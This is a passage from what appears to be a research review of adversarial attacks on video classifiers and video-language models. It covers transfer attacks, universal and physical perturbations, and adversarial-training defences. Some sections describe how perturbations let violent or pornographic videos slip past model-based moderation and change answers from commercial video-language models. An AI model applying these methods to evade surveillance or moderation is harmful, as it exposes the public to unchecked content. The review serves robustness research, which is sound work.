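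An ordinary attack fits the surrogate's own pattern of gradients over time, so it can be useless or even counterproductive against the target. The invented example below follows one pixel through five frames. The gradients measure how fast each model's loss rises as the pixel gets brighter.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's gradient | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
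| Target's gradient | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Ordinary attack | darker | darker | brighter | darker | darker |
| Surrogate's gradient, averaged over shifts | −0.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.1 |
| Attack using the average | darker | brighter | brighter | brighter | darker |

The ordinary attack raises the surrogate's loss by 1.4ε but lowers the target's by 0.8ε, because it darkens the frame that matters most to the target. Averaging the gradient over shifts of one frame in either direction spreads the strong signal to the neighbouring frames. The attack with the averaged gradient raises both losses by 1.0ε, so it is weaker on the surrogate but works on the target.

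Wei and colleagues' attack, Temporal Translation, does this with 15 copies of the clip, shifted by up to seven frames either way. Frames that drop off one end reappear at the other. The combined gradient is

g = Σᵢ ωᵢ · T₋ᵢ(∇J(Tᵢ(x), y)),  for i from −7 to 7

Here Tᵢ shifts the clip by i frames, T₋ᵢ shifts the gradient back into the original order, and the weights ωᵢ are largest for small shifts. Each step takes 15 gradient calculations instead of one.

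The attack fooled the targets on an average of 61.56% of Kinetics-400 clips and 48.60% of UCF101 clips. The six models in these tests were 50-layer and 101-layer versions of SlowFast, TPN and a non-local network (NL), which compares distant positions in the clip. The tests used one clip per class that all six models had classified correctly, and allowed changes of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit.

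More steps made the attack transfer less well. With NL-101 as the surrogate, Temporal Translation succeeded on about 67% of clips in one step but about 51% in ten. Repeated steps probably fit the perturbation more closely to the surrogate. Momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next, reduced this drop. On Kinetics-400, a ten-step attack with momentum had an average success rate of 40.60% without Temporal Translation's shifts and 63.50% with them.

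Some results fit this explanation less well. Shifting the frames to random positions reduced one-step success from 65.56% to 58.06%, and adding half a clip to every shift reduced it to 57.31%. If dependence on particular frames were the whole problem, large shifts should help at least as much as small ones. Some of the benefit may come from averaging out noise in the gradient, which works best when the shifted clips are nearly the same. The shifts also helped little when TPN-101 was the surrogate, which Wei and colleagues attribute to its lower sensitivity to timing.

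### Attacks computed on image models

An attacker may not need a video model. In *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, from the same group, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed perturbations on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Their attack, Image-to-Video (I2V), runs each frame through an image network and records the features in a middle layer. It then searches over 60 steps for a small change that makes the altered frame's features point in a different direction from the original's, as measured by cosine similarity. The altered frames are put back in order to form the adversarial video. The attack uses no action labels.

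The table shows the average success rate against the same six video models, again at 16/255.

| Image model used as surrogate | Kinetics-400 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 75.00% | 62.04% |
| AlexNet | 58.17% | 42.73% |
| VGG-16 | 55.25% | 35.81% |
| SqueezeNet | 54.25% | 38.61% |
| All four together | 77.88% | 65.68% |

ResNet-101 alone does almost as well as all four surrogates together, and much better than the other three. All six targets are built on three-dimensional versions of ResNet, so the best surrogate is the one most like the targets. The 77.88% may therefore overstate the success of an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture. Wei and colleagues say they trained the video models from scratch on Kinetics-400, so the resemblance doesn't come from copied weights.

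The results suggest that these models rely heavily on the appearance of single frames, since I2V changed most of the labels without any information about movement. This reliance is plausible for datasets in which one frame is often enough to identify the action. An older attack that flattens the features of the same image models reached at most 41% on Kinetics-400 and 21% on UCF101, so disturbing the picture does not by itself explain I2V's success.

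But the results don't show that the models ignore movement. A video network detects movement using the same early features that pick out edges and textures, so damaging those features also damages its information about movement. I2V also computes each frame's perturbation separately, and differences between the perturbations could look like movement. Running I2V on a model trained on Jester, where two gestures may differ only in direction, would help separate these effects. If it failed there, its success on Kinetics-400 would probably be due to changes in appearance.

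On Kinetics-400, some attacks computed on the video model TPN-101 and then fine-tuned for transfer did better than I2V. Wei and colleagues suggest that TPN-101 captures motion that image models miss.

### Adding time to image-based attacks

I2V computes the same perturbation for each frame regardless of frame order. *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wang, Guo and Wang, 2023) adds two components that use the rest of the video. The first blends pairs of frames equally and requires the blended perturbation to disrupt the blended image, so each frame's perturbation also depends on other frames. The second makes the image model's features for neighbouring altered frames less similar.

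With all four image models, the attack succeeded on 82.29% of Kinetics-400 clips and 72.61% of UCF101 clips. The researchers re-ran I2V and measured 78.83% and 68.16%, about four points lower on each dataset. The improvement over I2V was larger with VGG-16 alone, where success on Kinetics-400 rose from 56.42% to 69.50%.

Most of the improvement with VGG-16 came from blending. On its own, blending raised attack success on Kinetics-400 by almost ten points, while the neighbouring-frame component raised it by about two. A two-point difference is hard to interpret because the re-run of I2V on UCF101 differed from the original result by 2.5 points. But with ResNet-101 on UCF101, the neighbouring-frame component added about six points and blending only about two.

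BMTC, a transfer attack from 2025, also mixes images, but it blends in background frames from videos of other actions. It uses reinforcement learning to choose the backgrounds that mislead the surrogate most. The background's action label guides the attack, and an extra term keeps the gradients consistent from frame to frame. This is nearly the opposite of making neighbouring frames less alike, although BMTC constrains gradients and the other method constrains features.

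Kim, Son and colleagues used image models to compute a universal perturbation in *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023). The perturbation has 32 frames, which they optimised on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class. To imitate a video, they added different frames of the perturbation to the same photograph and made the resulting features as dissimilar as possible. For clips longer than 32 frames, the attacker repeats the perturbation.

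With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the perturbation fooled the six models on an average of 79.31% of Kinetics-400 videos, compared with 65.90% for a universal version of I2V. On UCF101, the figures were 51.96% and 30.48%, respectively. Shifting the perturbation by up to eight frames made little difference, which would help an attacker who doesn't know where each clip begins.

The gap between the datasets may have causes other than how much their videos depend on appearance. The UCF101 models were also more accurate without an attack, averaging 90.4% compared with 71.4% for the Kinetics-400 models, and may have had larger margins between the correct label and the next. Different denominators could also widen the gap. Kim and colleagues define success only as a wrong label, which could include videos that the models already got wrong, but they seem to have left those videos out on UCF101. One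 of their weaker attacks there has a success rate of 5.52% on TPN-101, which mislabelled 6.4% of videos even without an attack.

| Attack | Surrogate | One perturbation for all videos? | Kinetics-400 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Translation | One video model | No | 61.56% | 48.60% |
| I2V | Four image models | No | 77.88% | 65.68% |
| I2V with blending and dissimilar neighbours | Four image models | No | 82.29% | 72.61% |
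| Breaking Temporal Consistency | One image model | Yes | 79.31% | 51.96% |

All four rows use the same six architectures and a budget of 16/255, which makes them easier to compare than most results on video. But the targets are a narrow group, all related to ResNet. In the *ReToMe-VA* tests described earlier, Temporal Translation computed on a convolutional network rarely fooled the transformer TimeSformer. I2V and its successors might do better against transformers, but these results don't show whether they do. None of the titles counted for March to August 2026 is about a newer transfer attack on ordinary video classifiers.

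### A pattern taken from another video

The attack in *FeatureFool* alters a video without optimising anything for it. It starts with any other video and uses optical flow to find the frame with the most movement. It then runs a modified gradient calculation through C3D or I3D, keeping only positive values, to map the details in that frame that most affect the network's output. The attacker scales this map and adds it to every frame of the video to be disguised.

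In the main tests, which used 100 videos from each of three datasets, the attack succeeded against C3D and I3D on 70% to 74% of videos. The map in these tests came from the model under attack, so they don't measure transfer. When the map came from the other architecture, the attack succeeded on 64% to 68% of videos.

The small drop suggests that the pattern disturbs video networks in general. The pattern is also fairly strong, as the reported signal-to-noise ratios correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 8 to 9.5 steps on the 0–255 scale. A budget of 8/255 can't produce a root-mean-square change above 8, so most of these perturbations exceeded the usual limit. On UCF101, using a random frame instead of the one with the most movement reduced success from 70% to 53% for C3D and from 74% to 57% for I3D. An edge drawing of the same strength, made without any network, would be a useful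 comparison.

### Attacks through a shared pretrained model

*From Pretrain to Pain*, posted in November 2025, tests attacks on systems whose operators downloaded a pretrained video model and added layers for their own task, sometimes also fine-tuning the original weights. The attacker uses the original pretrained model as the surrogate, so they need its weights and have to know or guess which model the operator started from. The attack doesn't use the operator's task, labels, training data or added layers, and it doesn't query the operator's system.

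The attack, called TVA, pushes the pretrained model's features away from those of the original video. A second component is meant to make each altered frame's features match other frames better than the frame's own original. A third component separates the features of neighbouring altered frames.

One set of tests used temporal action detection, the task of finding when each action starts and ends in a long video. The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100, on the THUMOS14 dataset. All four systems use the pretrained model VideoMAE, and the perturbation budget is 8/255.

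| System | VideoMAE's weights | No attack | Simple feature attack | TVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | Unchanged | 50.40 | 6.73 | 0.12 |
| TriDet | Unchanged | 49.85 | 6.77 | 0.44 |
| DyFADet | Unchanged | 49.85 | 7.02 | 0.29 |
| AdaTAD | Fine-tuned | 53.17 | 19.18 | 4.07 |

Most of the damage comes from knowing the pretrained model, since the simple attack already brings every score below 20. In the first three systems, the attacker has the exact weights of the part that processes the video, so the test is close to a white-box attack. Fine-tuning protects AdaTAD a little. On Charades, a dataset of everyday activities at home, TVA lowered the four scores from 29.5–36.1 to 2.8–6.3.

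The component that separates neighbouring frames again contributed little. Adding it to the simple attack lowered the average score from 9.93 to 9.07, while adding the component that confuses frames with one another lowered it to 1.42. Adding both lowered it to 1.23.

### Video-language models

A video-language model passes a video through a visual encoder and uses a language model to answer questions about it. The encoder is often public, so an attacker can exploit it as in action detection. The next table shows how often TVA, computed on the encoder alone, turned a correct answer into a wrong one on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions. The budget is still 8/255.

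| Surrogate | Target | Recognising an action | Predicting an action | Understanding a procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageBind | Video-LLaVA | 71.88% | 66.67% | 21.05% |
| Q-Former | VideoChat2 | 57.14% | 53.85% | 34.38% |
| SigLIP | LLaVA-NeXT | 76.06% | 68.57% | 39.53% |

The samples are small because the researchers used 100 videos per task and counted only those the model first answered correctly. The action recognition percentages are consistent with totals of 32, 56 and 71 such videos, so the 71.88% for Video-LLaVA is probably 23 out of 32. TVA wasn't always the most effective attack. On VideoChat2, a standard attack with momentum did better, changing 66.07% of the action recognition answers.

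The results vary even more on MVBench, which has 20 kinds of question about video. Against Video-LLaVA, TVA changed an average of 42.10% of correct answers. The rate was 79.01% for fine-grained actions and 68.04% for interactions with objects, but only 18.82% for counting actions and 18.00% for the direction of movement. If the model answers some kinds of question mostly from the wording or by guessing, changing the video won't change its answers, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model is robust.

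The same paper reports transfer to two commercial models whose encoders aren't public. With SigLIP as the surrogate and the budget doubled to 16/255, TVA changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers about actions and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's. Some of these answers might have changed without an attack, because commercial models can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Asking each question twice about the unaltered video would show how often this happens.

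*FeatureFool* tests a use closer to content moderation by asking two models whether a video contains violence, crime or pornography. Of 60 harmful videos altered with its pattern, VideoLLaMA2 missed 77.5% of those showing violence or crime and 75% of the pornographic ones. ShareGPT4Video missed 72.5% and 70%. The models could have missed some of these videos without the attack, but probably not many, since they missed only 10% to 15% under the weakest attack in the comparison.

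### When attacked videos score better

The attack in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did far less damage. In their classification test, the researchers altered selected frames of 100 MVBench videos by up to 16/255, using a method designed for transfer. They ranked 16 models by the average drop in accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

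Four models did better on the attacked videos by this measure:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, attacked | Average drop in the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 1% | 1% | −4.5 |
| Long-LLaVA | 40% | 43% | −3.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52% | 54% | −1.6 |
| LiveCC | 65% | 66% | −1.0 |

Video-ChatGPT ranks first even though it classified only one video in 100 correctly, with or without the attack. Its score of −4.5 came entirely from its precision, which happened to rise from 15% to 33%, so the score is not a useful measure of its robustness.

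The other three models each classified one to three more videos correctly under attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training might explain why some models did better, but chance is a simpler explanation. A perturbation that has little effect on a model can still change a few uncertain answers, from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong.

Even the largest drop, from 41% to 33% for ShareGPT4Video, is weak evidence of an effect because the test used only 100 videos. The eight-point drop could have come from 14 answers changing from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. Across all 16 models, however, accuracy fell for 11 and rose for three, with an average drop of about three points. The attack probably had a small effect, but the test can't reliably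 rank the models.

In another part of the same benchmark, random noise added to some of the frames in 200 videos lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 26.2 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 41.9, whereas the transfer attack lowered each by five points. The noise wasn't limited to the same budget, so these results don't show that noise is the better attack. They show that these models' answers can depend heavily on the visual input, and that their small losses under the transfer attack aren't evidence of general robustness. The transfer attack's perturbation may have been a poor fit for their encoders, or the models may have skipped some of the altered frames.

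## Tests on live streams and in physical scenes

Most of the attacks described so far altered stored videos. Few experiments on action recognition deal with live streams or physical scenes, and the main live-stream experiment simulated the stream with clips from standard datasets.

### Not knowing where a clip begins

In their 2018 paper on real-time systems, Li and colleagues attacked C3D, which reads a stream through a sliding window of 16 frames. Their white-box attacker can alter the stream and knows the window's length and how far it moves each time, but not which frame it started on.

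To find out how much this matters, the researchers cut the UCF101 test videos into clips at all 16 possible starting points and attacked every clip with I-FGSM. This gave each frame a perturbation for every position it could occupy in a clip. When a frame came fifth in one clip and ninth in another, its two perturbations had an average correlation of only 0.39. Even when the two positions were adjacent, the correlation was between 0.32 and 0.47.

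Li and colleagues call this the boundary effect. If the model were linear and the perturbation followed its gradient, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that a misplaced perturbation shifts the score 39% as far as a correctly placed one of the same L2 size. That might still change some labels.

The correlations don't fall steadily with distance. Between the fifth position and the sixth, seventh, eighth and ninth, they are 0.40, 0.42, 0.34 and 0.39. Shifts by an even number of frames often do better than neighboring odd shifts, probably because most of C3D's pooling layers combine frames in pairs. The weak spots that Hwang and colleagues found in I3D had a similar cause.

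### A perturbation that works at every offset

The remedy is a universal perturbation of 16 frames that the attacker plays in a loop. Suppose the loop had only three frames, A, B and C. A classifier with a three-frame window would receive ABC, BCA or CAB, depending on where the window started. If all three orders fool the model, the attacker doesn't need to know the starting point.

Li and colleagues trained a neural network to generate such a perturbation, with a limit of 10 on each change, presumably on the 0–255 scale. They also wanted it to hide one chosen action and leave the others correctly labelled. With pₒ as the perturbation shifted by o frames and Q as the probability that C3D gives to a clip's true label, the training minimises

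λ Σ −log(1 − Q(x + pₒ)) + Σ −log Q(x + pₒ)

over all 16 shifts. The first sum covers clips of the chosen action and the second covers all other clips. If a clip of the chosen action keeps a probability of 0.9 for its true label, it adds 2.30λ to the total, but only 0.11λ if the probability falls to 0.1. For the other clips, the penalties are the other way round. Raising λ puts more weight on hiding the chosen action.

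The table compares this perturbation with two simpler ones. "Selective" means that the training tried to protect the other actions.

| Perturbation | Chosen action | Offset | Chosen action mislabelled | Other actions labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary universal | Apply Lipstick (UCF101) | None | 84.01% | 45.2% |
| Selective | Apply Lipstick | None | 84.49% | 88.03% |
| Selective | Apply Lipstick | Average of all | 68.26% | 84.19% |
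| Selective and shift-proof | Apply Lipstick | Average of all | 84.00% | 87.52% |
| Selective | Sliding hand right (Jester) | Average of all | 52.42% | 82.36% |
| Selective and shift-proof | Sliding hand right | Average of all | 85.14% | 81.03% |

Training on every shift had almost no downside on UCF101 and made a large difference on Jester, where frame order matters more. The attack was more noticeable than it may appear. C3D labelled 96.1% of UCF101 clips correctly without an attack, so the attack roughly tripled its error rate on the other actions, from about 4% to 12.5%.

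A third target action, shaking hands in Jester, was harder to hide because no other gesture in the dataset moves in a similar way. The shift-proof perturbation hid it in 79.03% of clips. It is unclear how many of the other gestures the model still classified correctly, because the paper gives two meanings for the figure 57.78%. In one place it is the simpler perturbation's success rate on shaking hands, and in another it is the share of other gestures still classified correctly under the shift-proof perturbation. If the second reading is right, the model mislabelled more than four in ten of the other gestures, and an operator would probably notice.

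### The same pattern on every frame

The shift-proof perturbations for UCF101 looked similar from frame to frame, so Li and colleagues tried repeating a single pattern on all 16 frames, which makes the offset irrelevant. On UCF101, the two success rates were 87.58% and 83.37%, about the same as for the 16-frame version. The paper gives the higher rate for the chosen action, but the order is uncertain because two sections of the paper give the corresponding 16-frame rates in opposite orders. For sliding hand right, the single pattern hid 84.64% of clips, almost as many as the 16-frame version. For shaking hands, it hid 70.92%, and only 54.83% of the other gestures kept their correct labels.

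The single pattern is probably the more practical attack where it works, because averaging neighbouring frames doesn't weaken it and the attacker doesn't have to time it.

The researchers tested both versions on dataset clips rather than an actual stream, simulating the offsets and adding the perturbation directly to C3D's small input frames. Someone intercepting a camera feed would have to alter the full-size frames, and the perturbation would have to still work after compression, shrinking and cropping.

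The success rates are also for single clips, whereas a live system classifies many clips of the same action. A UCF101 video of average length yields eleven clips. If each had an independent 84% chance of being mislabelled, all eleven would be mislabelled only about 15% of the time, so an alarm triggered by a single correctly labelled clip would usually still go off. Clips from the same video probably tend to fail together, which would help the attacker. A system that smooths its scores over time, as Li and colleagues describe, would be easier to fool than one that reacts to a single clip.

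### One colour offset per frame

Pony and colleagues (2021) designed their attack so that someone could carry it out with an ordinary lamp. It adds one colour offset of three numbers to each whole frame, for a total of 270 numbers over I3D's 90-frame clip. Like Li and colleagues, they assumed the attacker had full access to the model.

The search minimises how strongly the model's output favours the true label, plus two penalties. The first is the average squared size of the offsets. The second is the average squared difference between consecutive offsets, plus the average squared change between successive differences. For example, an offset that goes 0, 4, 8, 4, 0 has a larger size penalty than one that jumps from 0 to 8 for a single frame and back, with squares adding up to 96 instead of 64. But its penalty for change is only 160, compared with 512 for the jump, so its total penalty is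 lower when change is weighted heavily.

The part of the objective that pushes towards a wrong label drops to zero once that label leads by a set margin. From then on, the search only makes the flicker less visible. In one example, the label changed after 40 steps. The offsets then shrank, and the lead had settled at 0.05 by step 600.

The table shows how much larger the offsets on I3D became as the attack had to cover more situations.

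| Attack on I3D | Fooling rate | Average offset (share of pixel range) | Average change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for one video | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| One pattern for all videos of an action | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| One pattern for all videos | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| The same, without synchronisation | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

Pony and colleagues computed the universal pattern on about 20,000 Kinetics-400 videos and tested it on 5,000 others, leaving out videos the model already got wrong. For the last row, they shifted the pattern by a random number of frames in both training and testing, much as Li and colleagues did. An average offset of 18% is about 46 steps on the 0–255 scale, compared with the usual maximum of 8 for attacks on files. Only the attack on a single video, which averages about 2.6 steps, is small by that standard.

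Even unoptimised changes this large can confuse a model. The researchers tested this with random flicker, setting each value randomly to one of the two extremes of the computed pattern.

| Largest offset allowed | Random flicker | Computed universal flicker |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.2% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 23.6% | 58.4% |
| 15% | 34.2% | 78.1% |
| 20% | 48.0% | 93.0% |

At the largest limit, random flicker fooled I3D on nearly half the videos. Shuffling the computed offsets lowered their success rate from 93.0% to 42.0%, so their order accounts for about half of the effect. The paper's transfer results need the same caution. A pattern computed on R(2+1)D fooled another model, R3D, on 74.6% of videos, but random flicker fooled R3D on 54.6%.

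### The light bulb trials

For the physical trials, Pony and colleagues put a colour LED bulb in a room and controlled it over Wi-Fi. A camera filmed a person performing an action at 25 frames a second, and twice a second a computer ran I3D on the latest 90 frames. Since a lamp can't emit negative light, they varied its brightness above and below a baseline of about half its maximum. They also corrected for differences between the bulb's colours and the camera's response, and used smoother patterns because the bulb takes time to change.

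In one version, the attacker films the scene beforehand, computes a flicker pattern for that recording and plays it through a light bulb during a similar scene. The published example is a person ironing. While the bulb flickered, I3D's probability for ironing fell and its probability for drawing rose, although the person's position and clothes differed from those in the recording. The change took a few seconds because I3D's 90-frame input spans 3.6 seconds, and the earliest frames still showed the room under steady light.

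The other version plays the universal pattern, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene or the action. A diagram of the set-up shows juggling mislabelled as skydiving. Pony and colleagues acknowledge that people can see this flicker, and suggest using it where nobody is watching or where a viewer would take it for a fault in the picture. The flicker for a known scene could be much fainter, but they don't report measurements of how visible either pattern was in the room.

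The paper also doesn't report a success rate for the bulb or the number of rooms, people, actions or repetitions. The researchers posted videos of the trials, but selected examples can't show how often the attack fails. In a figure caption, *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* nevertheless attributes a 93% fooling rate to the LED bulb. That number comes from the experiment on video files and applies only to I3D.

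The trials show that a lamp can change a model's label for a real scene, but the paper describes no comparison with random flicker from the same bulb, so the computed pattern may not have been necessary. Filming 50 takes under each kind of light would be enough to detect a difference if the success rates were close to the 83% and 48% measured on video files.

### Printed patches and textures

A lamp changes the whole scene, while a printed pattern covers a small area and moves with whatever it is attached to. In *A motional but temporally consistent physical video examples*, Du, Wei and colleagues (2022) used patches against a real-time action recognition system and reported a success rate of 77.5%. Their method tracks a moving object to position the patch in each frame, then shares gradients across frames to produce one consistent pattern that someone can physically make. Du and colleagues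 describe this as the first physical attack on action recognition, although Pony and colleagues had published theirs the year before.

The reliability of the 77.5% figure depends on the number of trials. If it came from 31 successes in 40 trials, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 88%.

In the most recent test, *Across Viewpoints and Time* (October 2026), Xia, Ding and colleagues optimised one printable texture to work on different objects, seen from different angles and distances. They started with videos from Something-Something V2, which show people handling everyday objects, and chose a flat surface in each. For every frame, they estimated how the surface was turned and which parts a hand was covering, then used these estimates to draw the texture onto it.

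The attack first makes the model's internal features for all the altered videos more similar to one another than to those of the originals. It then lowers the probability of each correct label. Without the first stage, different videos tend to require conflicting changes to the texture.

On held-out videos with the texture added digitally, the attack fooled three models:

| Model | Black patch | Random texture | Optimised texture |
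|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA2-L | 5.6% | 4.9% | 34.7% |
| InternVideo2 | 2.9% | 0.3% | 25.7% |
| VideoMAE | 10.8% | 1.8% | 17.7% |

The comparison with a black patch makes these results easier to interpret than those of the bulb trials. On VideoMAE, just covering part of the object accounts for more than half of the attack's success.

The researchers then printed the texture, attached it to real objects and filmed people using them. It fooled V-JEPA2-L on 28.2% of the videos that the model had otherwise classified correctly. A printed texture from an older method, which optimises a pattern over many possible views, reached 23.1%. These percentages are consistent with 11 and 9 videos out of 39, so the new method's advantage could be as small as two videos. A digital version of the new texture, drawn onto real recordings, reached 25.8%, so printing and filming don't seem to have weakened the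 attack much. Strong blur did weaken it a lot in simulations.

An adversarial texture seems to work much better when it is optimised to follow the surface it appears on. In the related task of predicting the next action in kitchen videos, a texture optimised along the surface's actual path fooled three models on an average of 41.1% of held-out videos, compared with 6.6% for one optimised at a fixed position in the picture.

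| Physical test | What the attacker changes | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Pony and colleagues, 2021 | Colour of the room's light | Examples only |
| Du and colleagues, 2022 | Patch that moves with an object | 77.5% |
| Xia and colleagues, 2026 | Texture printed and attached to an object | 28.2% |

The methods can't be ranked by success rate because the models and scenes differ. Xia and colleagues also attacked a much newer model and required a single texture to work across many objects and actions.

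### Physical attacks in surveys

Physical attacks on image models are far more common than those on video models. Three surveys include tables of attacks, but the tables overlap and are meant to be representative rather than complete.

Three papers that list physical attacks include only one on action recognition, the flickering bulb. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) has 57 entries in a version updated in 2025. They include the bulb, eleven entries on detecting people, nine on recognising traffic signs and seven on detecting vehicles. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* lists 25 attacks, including the bulb. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists 46, none of them on action recognition, although the bulb paper was already out.

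None of the three tables includes Du and colleagues' patches, so the surveys' counts are too low. Adding the patches and the 2026 texture brings the total to only three, compared with several dozen attacks on still images. There may be others, particularly attacks on gesture recognition or skeleton-based recognition.

Wei, Pu and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because an action recognition model reads a sequence of frames, so the attacker has to update the perturbation in each one, and a printed patch can't change that quickly. This explanation is less convincing now that printed patterns have fooled such models in two papers. Li and colleagues' results on UCF101 had already suggested in 2018 that a perturbation doesn't always need to change over time.

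The effort these experiments take may be a better explanation. Photographing a printed patch gives an immediate result, but testing action recognition requires people to repeat whole actions under controlled conditions. Xia and colleagues recorded each sample three times, once without a patch, once with the texture and once with a plain white patch.

### Systems in actual use

Researchers have attacked image recognition systems that people use. Wei, Pu and colleagues describe a translucent sticker on a camera lens that made Tesla's driver-assistance system mistake red lights for green, and makeup that fooled face recognition services from Face++ and Microsoft.

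None of the three surveys describes a comparable test on action recognition in a surveillance, driving or moderation system. Li and colleagues used dataset clips, Pony and colleagues ran I3D on their own computer, and Xia and colleagues say they did not try their attack on operational systems. Du and colleagues call their target a real-time system, but it may not have been deployed.

The closest evidence comes from attacks on uploaded files. The 2017 attack on Google's video-labelling service replaced whole frames, and the 2025 tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 mini targeted general-purpose models answering questions about short videos. Neither shows how an attack would affect a camera system that continuously monitors for particular actions.

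Someone trying to evade a surveillance system may not need to attack its action recognition model. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a survey of attacks on person detection, tracking and low-light monitoring, notes that surveillance systems rarely consist of one detector applied to separate frames. If a system first finds people and then classifies what each is doing, hiding from the first step also defeats the second. Researchers have tested many more physical attacks on person detectors than on action recognition models.

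## Experiments on defending video classifiers

A defence can retrain the classifier on adversarial examples, alter each video before classifying it, or flag suspicious videos. Some researchers have also tried to prove that no small perturbation can change a video's label. In most of these experiments, the result depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the defence. An unaware attacker computes a perturbation to fool the classifier alone, while an adaptive attacker designs it to get past the defence as well.

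### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(F(x + δ; θ), y) ],  with every value of δ between −ε and ε

The inner maximization is an attack, since it finds the perturbation δ that most increases the loss J for the current weights. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, averaged over the training videos.

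Researchers usually approximate the inner maximum with PGD, and each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. With ten steps, one weight update takes eleven forward-backward passes instead of one. The same is true for images, but each pass takes more computation for video. If a 16-frame clip takes as much computation as 16 images, one update takes as much as 176 passes on a single image. The backward pass also uses the intermediate results for every frame, so fewer clips than images fit in memory at once.

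In *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, Kinfu and Vidal (2022) trained a 3D convolutional network on UCF101 in several ways and attacked each version with PGD. PGD uses each version's own gradients, so the attacker takes this defence into account.

| Training | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 2.65% | 2.38% | 2.11% |
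| Budget 8/255, strongest attack | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| Budget 8/255, larger PGD steps | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% |
| Budget rising from 0 to 12/255 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% |
| Budget 8/255, plus a cleaning network | 81.1% | 72.6% | 63.8% | 56.6% |

Training against the strongest attack gave surprisingly poor results. Kinfu and Vidal found that PGD at 8/255 did the most damage with steps of about 1.8/255, but training with the weaker attack, which used steps of 8/255, produced a better model. The strongest attacks may be too hard to learn from early in training. The rising budget fits this explanation, since reversing it so that the largest perturbations came first lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 29.2% to 11.5%.

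Kinfu and Vidal also conclude that training with a smaller perturbation budget makes a model more robust, but their results only partly support this. When the step size equalled the budget, training at 4/255 gave 19.9% accuracy against attacks of 8/255, while training at 8/255 gave 23.3%.

The last row looks best, but its attacks did not target the cleaning network, which processes each video before the classifier. The 63.8% is therefore weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an adaptive attacker. In a separate test on 100 videos, a version of this combined defence scored higher under the four kinds of attack used in its training (81.9% to 86.6%) than on unaltered videos (79.3%).

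*Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* replaces the multi-step attack with a single PGD step. This saves time, but models trained this way can resist single-step attacks while remaining vulnerable to stronger ones. To counter this, the method uses a blur filter to separate each frame's fine detail from its broad shapes, then combines the shapes with detail from a different frame. This discourages the model from relying on fine detail, where much of the perturbation lies. A stronger form of this alteration also mixes the detail spatially, and an extra loss term penalises the model for predicting differently on the weakly and strongly altered versions of a video.

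All the models below trained with a budget of 8/255 and faced AutoAttack at 10/255.

| Model and dataset | Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18, UCF101 | Multi-step | 42.53% | 30.44% | 102 min |
| 3D ResNet-18, UCF101 | Kinfu and Vidal's adaptive budget | 41.10% | 32.09% | 130 min |
| 3D ResNet-18, UCF101 | Fast method | 44.51% | 35.71% | 40 min |
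| Video Swin, UCF101 | Multi-step | 40.22% | 27.14% | 372 min |
| Video Swin, UCF101 | Fast method | 61.65% | 46.15% | 115 min |
| 3D ResNet-18, HMDB-51 | Multi-step | 15.72% | 11.81% | 61 min |
| 3D ResNet-18, HMDB-51 | Fast method | 36.90% | 29.15% | 24 min |

The paper's advertised speed-up of nearly 490% is relative to OUDefend, a slower defence that adds a restoration network. The fast method is about 2.5 to 3.2 times as fast as ordinary multi-step training. The single PGD step accounts for most of the method's robustness. Under AutoAttack at 16/255, the 3D ResNet-18's accuracy on UCF101 was about 1% with ordinary training, 20% with the single step alone and 31% with the full method.

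The paper's PGD results are harder to trust. On HMDB-51, the multi-step model correctly labelled 15.72% of unaltered videos but 26.42% of videos under PGD, which suggests the two figures come from different videos or different procedures. The AutoAttack scores are never higher than the scores without an attack.

Even without adversarial training, these models were far less accurate on UCF101 than Kinfu and Vidal's network, probably because that network was pretrained on more than 650,000 other videos. It is not yet known whether the fast method works as well on a network pretrained this way.

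### Shuffling the frames

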